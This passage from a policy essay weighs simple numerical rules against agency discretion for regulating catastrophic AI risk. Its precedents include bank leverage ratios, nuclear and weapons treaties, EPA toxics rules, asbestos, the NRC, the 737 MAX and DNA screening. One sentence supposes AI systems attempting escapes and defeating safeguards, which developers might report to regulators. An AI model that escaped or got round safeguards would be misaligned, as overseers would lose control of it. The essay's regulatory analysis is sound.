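Imperfect proxies might still do better than more sophisticated methods, and the best evidence for this comes from banking. In a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued that financial regulators should use rules of thumb because nobody can calculate the chance of a financial crisis. His example was a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

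Banks have to fund part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. The international Basel agreements mainly use a risk-weighted ratio, which counts safe assets for less. If the bank's assets counted for 40 per cent of their value on average, its risk-weighted ratio would be 10 per cent. The first agreement, in 1988, used five weights and took up 30 pages. Later versions let banks calculate weights with their own models, and a large bank might have to estimate several million numbers.

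Haldane and Madouros tested both ratios on about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. The simplest measure tested, the market value of a bank's shares relative to its unweighted assets, explained about ten times as much as the most complex one.

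They attribute the result to overfitting, which happens when a model with many adjustable numbers picks up accidents in its data. For example, one study they cite found that splitting money equally between assets beat a mathematically optimised portfolio unless the investor had more than 250 years of data. The problem seems even worse for AI catastrophes, of which there are no past examples.

The result did not hold among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. For these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complicated measures may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. Alternatively, they suggest, the leverage ratio may have stopped predicting failure because American banks already had to meet one, which gave them a reason to buy riskier assets.

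This second possibility is the main objection to simple rules. A bank with a leverage ratio of 4 per cent can sell its government bonds and buy risky loans, which raises its expected profits and its risk but leaves the ratio unchanged. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it. The Clearing House's *TCH Publishes Research Note on Shortcoming of the Leverage Ratio* (2016) makes this objection. It reports that many banks with excellent leverage ratios failed in the crisis, and that leverage requirements were already leading banks to withdraw from low-risk business. The Clearing House represents large banks, which had an interest in weaker requirements, but banks do have the incentive it describes.

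Another test by Haldane and Madouros makes gaming a more plausible reason for the leverage ratio's poor showing, because it suggests that complexity did little to help predict which small banks would fail. They fitted a model with five indicators to random samples of the small American banks and used it to predict which of the others would fail. With a sample of 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failure. With 1,000, it still did worse than a single measure of cash and other easily sold assets.

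Complicated rules can also be gamed, since a bank that calculates its own risk weights can choose ones that understate its risks. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, looked for evidence of this. They also found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than leverage in some settings. Haldane and Madouros would give the two ratios equal standing. The risk-weighted limit would then constrain a bank that bought riskier assets, and the leverage limit would constrain one that understated its risks.

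AI regulators could copy this by combining a limit on computation or perplexity with tests of what a model can do, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. They would also need to watch for signs that their measures were failing. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators will always be behind if they replace each test that stops working with a better one.

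The banking evidence supports a fixed law less than it first appears to. Kaplow distinguished how complex a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. Haldane and Madouros compared a simple rule with Basel's risk weights, which are also rules, though very complicated ones, and not with an official's judgement. They also wanted more judgement, from fewer but much more experienced supervisors with a smaller rulebook.

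Even with a simple rule, regulators had to decide what the number should be. The third Basel agreement set the minimum leverage ratio at 3 per cent. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis, but they could do so only because the crisis had already happened.

### Nuclear agreements and measurable precursors

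Nuclear agreements give some hope that governments can set a good numerical limit before a disaster. They often limit the materials and equipment that a country needs to make a weapon, because inspectors can measure these more easily than they can judge a government's intentions. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer, and limited the stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms.

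These limits made cheating easier to see. In 1992 inspectors in North Korea found that samples of its nuclear material did not match the amount of plutonium it had declared. Iran stayed within its main limits until after the United States left the agreement in 2018, and inspectors could report exactly when it exceeded them in 2019. But measuring the material did not stop either country from producing more. Inspectors also have to know where to look. Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared, and they discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Precursor limits are also only part of the reason that few states have nuclear weapons, since alliances, sanctions and the cost of a bomb programme helped too.

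Arms control has also relied on proxies that became worse measures of the danger. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both countries then fitted more missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals became more destructive while staying within the launcher limit.

Nuclear material is an unusually stable proxy because physics determines how much of it a bomb needs. Skilled designers can build one with less than the agency's figures, but the amount needed does not fall threefold every year. If it had, 25 kilograms would have shrunk to less than half a gram within ten years, and inspectors could not have controlled it.

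Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to highly enriched uranium. They are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. But chips have many more civilian uses, so a strict limit on them would stop a much larger amount of harmless work. A fixed number of chips can also train more capable models as methods improve. And a country needs more uranium to build a second bomb, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Limits on chips do little to stop copies of a dangerous model, so they have to prevent the first one.

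A more direct measure of the danger would stay on target longer, but regulators would get the result later. Inspectors can estimate computation before training starts and measure perplexity during training. They can test whether a model helps people build weapons only once there is a model to test, and by then someone may already have stolen it.

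## How statutes and agencies have handled earlier hazards

Five American cases give some evidence on how statutes and agencies perform: toxic air pollution, industrial chemicals, nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology. None of them is a fair experiment, because Congress chose which problems to settle by statute and which to leave to an agency, and it tended to settle by statute the ones it already understood.

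### Toxic air pollutants

Air pollution comes closest to a fair test because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated it under two very different laws. From 1970 the Clean Air Act let EPA decide which pollutants were hazardous and required it to set a limit with "an ample margin of safety" for each one it listed. EPA listed only eight substances in 20 years and finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

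EPA accomplished little with two decades of discretion, but the law itself gave the agency reason to avoid listing pollutants. Scientists could not identify a harmless dose for many carcinogens, so a literal reading of the law would have required zero emissions and closed whole industries. EPA could avoid imposing that requirement by leaving a substance off the list.

By 1990 Congress knew much more about what factories were releasing, because a 1986 law had made companies report it. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary Title III* puts the total at about 2.7 billion pounds a year and cites agency studies suggesting the pollution might cause 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths annually. Congress then listed 189 pollutants in the statute, so EPA no longer had to show that each was hazardous before acting.

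Congress also replaced the test for setting limits. EPA now had to group plants by industry and base each group's limit on what its cleanest members already achieved. In a group of 100 existing plants, for example, EPA averages the performance of the best 12, and every large plant has to do at least that well. EPA could set these limits without knowing how many cancers each chemical caused. It considered the remaining health risk within eight years after setting the standard. Congress added deadlines, and if EPA missed one by more than 18 months, plants had to apply for individual limits.

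Emissions halved afterwards, from 7.2 million tons a year in 1990–1993 to 3.6 million in 2011, according to EPA's *Air Toxics Emissions*. EPA (2020) put the fall at 74 per cent by 2017.

It is hard to tell how much of this the list achieved. EPA's *Fact Sheet Second Integrated Urban Air Toxics Report to Congress* credits controls on industrial and other stationary sources with removing about 1.5 million tons a year by 2012. But EPA reports a similar reduction from vehicles and other mobile sources, which come under a different part of the Act. EPA's *Air Toxics* also reports that emissions had dropped 23 per cent by 1996, before most of the new factory standards took effect.

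The figures are also unreliable. Most are estimates, EPA changed its methods over time, and adding up emissions in tons gives a mild solvent the same weight as a potent carcinogen. Formaldehyde emissions rose 5 per cent by 2011 while the total halved. An internal evaluation, EPA (2004), concluded that the agency was not certain how much progress it had made.

Studies of individual rules give firmer evidence. In *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, Fraas and Egorenkov (2017) examined five of the most expensive early rules. They found important reductions in pollution at printing plants and paper mills between a rule's publication and its compliance date, although the mills cut less than EPA had forecast. The 1990 law therefore probably did reduce pollution, but by much less than the national totals suggest.

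EPA still missed most of its deadlines after the list was written into law. The GAO counted 338 requirements in the 1990 amendments with deadlines before April 2005, and EPA met 256 of them late. EPA finished the standards for large plants four years behind schedule, partly because the programme had low priority and little money, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The later reviews were delayed even longer. EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) found 93 of them overdue, almost half by more than five years. Still, campaigners could sue over a missed deadline, whereas before 1990 they had to argue that EPA should have listed a pollutant.

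The list has also barely changed. Since 1990 EPA has removed four substances and added one. A bill introduced in 2026 would add PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals".

The limits are easier to change than the list. In 2024 EPA tightened its requirements for six pollutants at more than 200 petrochemical plants. Gardiner (2026), in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*, reports that the Trump administration has since exempted scores of plants and is rewriting the rule. The exemptions rely on a clause that lets the president exempt a plant if the necessary technology is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the exemptions, says in *A Free Pass to Polluters* that no president had used the clause in 55 years, and that Trump used it seven times in 2025. Its count illustrates how a law that binds everyone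 can contain an exception that goes unused for decades. In February 2026 EPA also repealed limits on mercury and other metals from power stations that it had tightened two years earlier.

The 1990 law took a different approach to catastrophic accidents. A leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and a leak in West Virginia injured hundreds the next year. Congress told EPA to list the most dangerous substances and the quantities that would trigger regulation. Plants holding more than those quantities have to write a plan that includes a worst-case scenario. To supplement the list, Congress imposed a general duty to run a safe facility, which also covers extremely hazardous substances not on the list, and created an independent board to investigate accidents.

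### PCBs and asbestos

In the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress banned one group of chemicals by name, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), and left EPA to deal with about 62,000 others already in use. PCBs are oily liquids that manufacturers used mainly in electrical equipment. The Act ended their manufacture from January 1979 and most sales from that July.

EPA still had to decide what counted as an exception. It exempted materials with less than 50 parts per million of PCBs and classified most existing electrical equipment as "totally enclosed", a category of use the Act allowed. In 1980 a federal appeals court rejected both decisions because EPA had not justified them. The Act was specific enough for the judges to hold EPA to it.

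PCBs were easy to ban, though. A Swedish chemist had found them in wildlife in 1966, and cooking oil contaminated with them had poisoned well over a thousand people in Japan in 1968. One company, Monsanto, made nearly all the American supply. It began restricting sales in the early 1970s and stopped production in 1977, before the ban took effect.

Asbestos was much harder to regulate, because it was in thousands of products and substitutes were not always available. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA ordered manufacturers to phase out most of these products. It estimated that this would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule in 1991. The 1976 Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure, and the judges held that EPA had not properly compared the ban with milder ones. They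 particularly criticized the ban on asbestos pipe, which by EPA's own figures would cost at least $128 million to save three lives.

EPA did not try to ban another established chemical under that part of the Act for more than 20 years. The Senate passed an asbestos ban in 2007, but the House did not, and Congress did not remove the "least burdensome" test until 2016. In March 2024, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American industry still used. This was the first ban under the revised provision, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specialises in chemicals.

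The new ban has also narrowly survived. In June 2025 EPA said it would reconsider the rule, a process that could have taken two and a half years, but it dropped the plan within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban, but only because none of the challengers had shown in time that the rule injured them. Engelhardt explains in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that the industry associations had barely addressed the issue in their opening brief. Gelman adds in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026) that the steelworkers' union described thousands of exposed workers but didn't identify any of them.

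The judges never considered whether EPA's evidence was good enough, and another case suggests that EPA might have lost if they had. In September 2026, a different panel of the same court struck down EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the Act requires "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agencies face, and that EPA cannot dismiss contrary information without a robust justification.

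The direct ban was much faster. PCB production ended within three years of the Act, while EPA took 35 years to get from its first asbestos ban to its second. But the comparison is uneven, because Congress banned one well-understood product with one main maker and gave EPA a demanding legal test for everything else. The asbestos case is at least as much evidence against that test as against agencies.

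Lawsuits probably did more than statutes or agencies to end the use of asbestos. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld a claim by a sick insulation worker, and many thousands of other claims followed. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes that year to a few hundred by the early 2020s, although workplace limits and public fear of asbestos also contributed. But liability worked slowly because the diseases take decades to appear. The largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and many victims received only a fraction of what it owed them. More than 2,000 Americans a year still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

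### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had a powerful agency from the start, but for 20 years that agency had two conflicting jobs. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian reactors and to make sure they were safe. Hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and that the commission had discouraged them from saying so. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

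The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. The NRC estimates that about two million people nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than that of a chest X-ray. A presidential commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment and neglecting the people who ran it. The NRC then placed more inspectors at plants and tightened operator training, and the industry set up its own institute to inspect and compare plants.

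No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. Plants also became more reliable as they became safer, running at over 90 per cent of capacity in recent years, up from less than 60 per cent around 1980.

This record is too short to prove that a large release of radiation is as unlikely as engineers believe. American plants have run for somewhat more than 4,000 reactor-years without one, which rules out a yearly chance above about 3 in 4,000 per reactor, at 95 per cent confidence. Across the country's 94 reactors, the yearly risk could still be about 7 per cent. Engineers base their far lower estimates on studies of how individual parts fail.

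There was also a near miss in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general found that the cost to the plant's owner had influenced this decision. The pressure to keep plants running had persisted even after regulation was separated from the promotion of nuclear power.

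Critics make the opposite complaint, that the NRC was so cautious that it stopped the industry from building. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only four in 1975, and none for three decades after 1978, a timing that fits this complaint. But in the same years growth in electricity demand fell from 7 per cent a year, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors.

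Regulation made reactors more expensive, especially when the NRC changed requirements after Three Mile Island and builders had to redo finished work. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and other researchers at MIT attributed more than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. The researchers could not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of soft factors, since stricter rules also create more work for supervisors.

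Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued licences to build and operate 14 large reactors, but companies have finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The review for Vogtle took about four years and construction took eleven, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate. The owners of two more reactors, in South Carolina, spent about $9 billion before abandoning them in 2017. Construction never started on most of the other ten.

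So the NRC did not stop those reactors by refusing permission, but it may still have deterred companies from proposing others. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, applied for approval of its design at the end of 2016 and waited until January 2023 for the final rule. A company with less money might have given up. Excessive caution also leads to deaths if utilities burn coal instead, since coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. People blame the NRC for an accident but not for those deaths, so it has a reason to be too careful.

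Congress and the president have recently tried to correct this. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June, he dismissed one of its five commissioners.

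The NRC can evidently move faster. It completed its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. It will take years to find out whether it can do this across many unfamiliar designs without missing something.

Another order from May 2025 deserves more attention from people who want an AI agency. It created a programme that lets the Department of Energy authorise certain test reactors without an NRC licence. The department also funds and promotes nuclear power, so the order partly restores the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974.

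### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Flying has become far safer under a system that gives officials a great deal of discretion. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that airline passengers worldwide faced a 1 in 350,000 chance of death per boarding between 1968 and 1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022. The risk was about 39 times lower in the later period, even though that period includes both crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

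Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019.

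The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. The FAA has long delegated work to engineers at manufacturers. It used to appoint many of these engineers directly, but a system it adopted in 2005 let companies select and manage them. By November 2016, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit.

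Delegation mattered because Boeing changed its MCAS software late in the design. An early safety assessment described a version that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees, and could do so repeatedly. Key FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA still had the legal authority to examine MCAS itself, but it no longer knew enough about the software to recognize the need.

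The FAA's response to the first crash is harder to excuse. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

Congress shares some of the responsibility. It had repeatedly encouraged the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash. In 2020 it reversed course, requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf. The FAA also resumed issuing the final certificate for each new MAX itself. It began returning some of that work to Boeing in September 2025, less than two years after a panel blew off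 an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air.

The FAA would have to be much larger if it stopped delegating certification work to manufacturers. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that this would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. Aircraft that manufacturers helped to certify also contributed to the long decline in aviation deaths, so the MAX case does not prove that all delegation is dangerous. It does suggest that an agency needs enough experts of its own to notice when a company's account is incomplete.

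The FAA does not deserve all the credit for safer flying. Better engines, simulators and navigation also helped, and airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes because passengers hear about every one. Aviation's greatest advantage is probably how much regulators and airlines can learn. Independent investigators publish what went wrong in each crash, pilots can report their own mistakes with little fear of punishment, and the FAA handles about 45,000 flights a day, which provide many chances to spot problems.

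Congress has sometimes turned lessons from accidents into specific rules. After an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The FAA and its contractors had been developing this technology for years, so Congress could order airlines to install something that already worked.

Even this system can fail to act on hazards it has recorded. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near the airport.

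### Dangerous biology

Biology has no such record, because nobody has caused a pandemic with an engineered virus, as far as anyone can prove, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. The United States already regulates possession of more than 60 dangerous pathogens and toxins through a list that government scientists maintain. In 1996, Congress first ordered controls on shipping them, after a man with white-supremacist connections bought plague bacteria by mail. It extended the controls to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

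Listing a pathogen does not stop someone from building it. Researchers made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002, and a Canadian team announced in 2017 that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. One proposal would therefore require every company that sells made-to-order DNA to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity.

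Many companies already screen orders voluntarily, but not very well. In an experiment described in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own. A customer could also split an order among several companies, each of which would see only a harmless-looking piece. To catch this, the companies would have to share information, which requires some central body even under a uniform rule.

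The test for a dangerous sequence can become outdated too. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that their genetic code no longer resembled the originals, and that screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. An update to the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. A law that specified the old method would have required everyone to use software with a known flaw.

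Research itself is harder to screen. In 2011 two laboratories changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought such work would help scientists recognise a coming pandemic, while critics thought it might start one. A rule against making any virus more transmissible would be simple, but it could also prohibit ordinary work on vaccines. The government has mostly relied on reviews by the agencies that fund the research, so the same agencies promote and regulate the work, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

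The Risky Research Review Act, a bill from Senator Rand Paul, would create an independent nine-member board with power to block federal funding for high-risk experiments. The board would separate reviewers from funders, but a privately funded laboratory could ignore it. A uniform screening law would cover that laboratory's DNA orders, but not its experiments on viruses it already had. The two proposals address different routes to the same danger, so there is little reason to choose only one.

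The country currently has neither. A federal policy from 2024 would have made recipients of government research money buy DNA only from companies that screen. It covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and would have lowered the threshold to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days and to write a stricter policy on dangerous research within 120. They missed both deadlines. In 2026 senators from both parties introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require the Department of Commerce to make screening compulsory. Neither that bill nor Paul's has become law.

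This case cannot show which approach prevents catastrophes, because a country would have had no engineered pandemic so far whether its screening was perfect or nonexistent.

### What the cases have in common

Wherever Congress wrote a good specific rule, others had already done most of the research. Factories had reported their emissions before Congress listed 189 pollutants, chemists had found PCBs in wildlife, and engineers had built collision-warning equipment. Congress then added a decision to act that officials could not easily avoid, which agencies often lacked. Agencies still had to fill in the details, and most of the delays came at that stage.

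The rules also came long after the warnings. The starting dates below are debatable, and governments took other measures in between, but the delays are so long that the exact starting year hardly matters.

| Danger | An early warning | A specific federal requirement | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Discovery in wildlife, 1966 | Ban on manufacture, 1979 | 13 |
| Chemical plant disasters | Bhopal, 1984 | Deadline for accident plans, 1999 | 15 |
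| Mid-air collisions | Crash over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people, 1956 | Deadline for warning equipment on large airliners, 1993 | 37 |
| Asbestos | Major study of insulation workers, 1964 | Ban on remaining uses of chrysotile, 2024 | 60 |
| Made-to-order DNA | Synthesis of poliovirus, 2002 | None | 24 so far |

Statutes do not look clearly faster than agencies in these cases. Congress wrote or ordered the requirements on PCBs, accident plans and collision equipment, and the collision equipment requirement took almost three times as long as the one on PCBs. The country survived the delays. Asbestos killed people gradually, and a plane crash killed at most a few hundred at a time, so each death or crash added to the evidence for a better rule.

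Regulators of a catastrophic technology might not be able to learn from disasters safely, which makes nuclear power the most useful precedent despite its mixed record. Nuclear regulators could not wait for a large American release of radiation, so they studied partial failures, tested components and calculated how small faults might combine. An AI regulator could study failed safeguards and attempted escapes in the same way if developers had to report them. But the NRC knew about the danger at Davis-Besse before workers found the hole in the reactor vessel head, and the FAA had estimated the risk of more 737 MAX crashes before the second one. Both agencies had the legal power to act on these warnings, but they let the reactor and the planes keep operating.

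## How much government a universal rule needs

Enforcing a clear rule can take far more staff than writing it, even if, as supporters hope, the rule spares governments the kind of judgement that went wrong at Davis-Besse and over the 737 MAX.

Any safety law gives a government three tasks: deciding what the law requires in a particular case, detecting violations, and punishing them. A bright-line rule mainly makes the first easier. Officials who enforce a limit on the size of training runs don't have to judge whether a model is safe. Punishment gets a little easier too, because prosecutors only have to prove that a run exceeded the limit. But the rule doesn't make it easier to find out which data centre has exceeded it.

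American export controls on AI chips show that a rule can require little judgment and still be hard to enforce. The controls use performance to define which chips companies may not sell to China, so nobody has to judge whether a particular chip is dangerous. Even so, Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had one officer to check exports across Southeast Asia and Australia.

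Licensing, like a ban, requires an agency to detect and punish violations, because a company could operate without applying for a licence. Replacing a licence with a ban therefore saves the cost of expert reviewers, who are hard to recruit, but not the cost of inspectors.

### What it takes to deter a violation

Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $2 billion, and the government has a one in ten chance of catching it. The expected fine is a tenth of the full fine, so the full fine must exceed $20 billion to make the violation unprofitable.

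| Chance of detection | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | $2.2 billion |
| 1 in 2 | $4 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion |

These figures assume that the company keeps its gain and cares only about money. If the government also confiscates the gain, each fine can be $2 billion lower, which makes little difference when detection is unlikely.

Fines under current AI laws are far below $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 20,000 violations to reach that sum. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, which reaches $20 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $667 billion. A company with a turnover below about $67 billion would be fined less than the $2 billion it gained, so it would profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. The state laws mostly require disclosure,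 and a company gains much less than $2 billion by filing a report late. But the same fines would be far too small to enforce a ban on training, because a violator would gain an entire new model.

Larger fines would have the same limit as damages, since a company cannot pay more than it has. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence might also expect to gain far more than $2 billion. Prison, which the Sanders-Casar bill would allow, punishes the people who made the decision instead of shareholders. But criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and convicting an executive requires investigators who can prove what that person knew.

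Losing permission to operate is a much heavier penalty. If a company worth $1 trillion faced a one in ten chance of closure, its expected loss would be $100 billion, or 50 times the gain in the example. The threat has to be believable to work, and a government might hesitate to close a company whose models its armed forces and banks use every day. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI*, suggests a narrower penalty, in which a company that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run.

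Physical control of chips works by prevention, so the government doesn't need to guess what a violation is worth. It is also more practical for chips than for most technologies. Belfield notes that one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But a government can only withhold or disable chips if it knows where they are, so physical control still requires detection.

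### Two weapons bans

The bans on biological and chemical weapons are the closest thing to a test of what inspectors add to a universal rule.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| International staff | None of its own until 2006, now about 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly cost of the international body | About $2 million | About €80 million |
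| Routine inspections | None | About 240 commercial plants a year, as well as weapons sites |
| Best-known violator | The Soviet Union | Syria |

Under the biological convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government expanded its weapons programme at about the time the ban took effect. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted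 to it in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check what countries declare and watch the weapons being destroyed. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. It finished 11 years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed, but because inspectors verified the destruction, other countries did not have to rely on American reports.

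The inspectors had less success finding what countries did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW had confirmed their destruction by early 2016. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the UN held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had declared fewer than 30 sites. After that government fell, the OPCW estimated in 2025 that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme.

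OPCW experts had reported gaps in Syria's declaration for years, so its cheating was not wholly a failure of detection. Punishing the cheating was harder because Russia used its UN veto to protect Syria. The United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, and the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The treaty also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no country has ever done so.

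The two bans differed in more than inspection. Countries agreed the chemical convention after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of huge, ageing stockpiles. Chemical weapons are also easier to find than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent and has to store it somewhere, but a laboratory can regrow a bacterial weapon from a vial in a freezer. A vaccine factory can have much of the same equipment as an anthrax factory. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they left very suspicious but without proof. Inspections from 1975 would probably have made the Soviet programme smaller or more expensive, but they might not have ended it.

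Both conventions also allow peaceful work with dangerous materials, so their inspectors sometimes have to judge what a material is for. The chemical convention reduces this problem with some clear-cut rules, including a limit of one tonne per country on the most dangerous chemicals.

A large AI data centre is like a chemical weapons stockpile, because it is bulky, expensive and hard to move. A trained model, or a better training method, is more like a vial of a biological agent. The record of the chemical and biological weapons conventions suggests that inspectors would be much better at controlling chips than models or ideas.

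### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful universal rule has almost no international staff. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined, and together they have ended about 99 per cent of production and use. The protocol has no inspectors, and countries report their own figures to a secretariat of about 20 people.

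Other conditions made this possible. Only a few companies made most CFCs, and they developed substitutes. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A common fund has given poorer countries more than $4 billion to help them comply. National governments did most of the enforcement. The United States amended its Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals, as Scher and colleagues note, and gave the job of enforcing the ban to an existing agency with thousands of employees.

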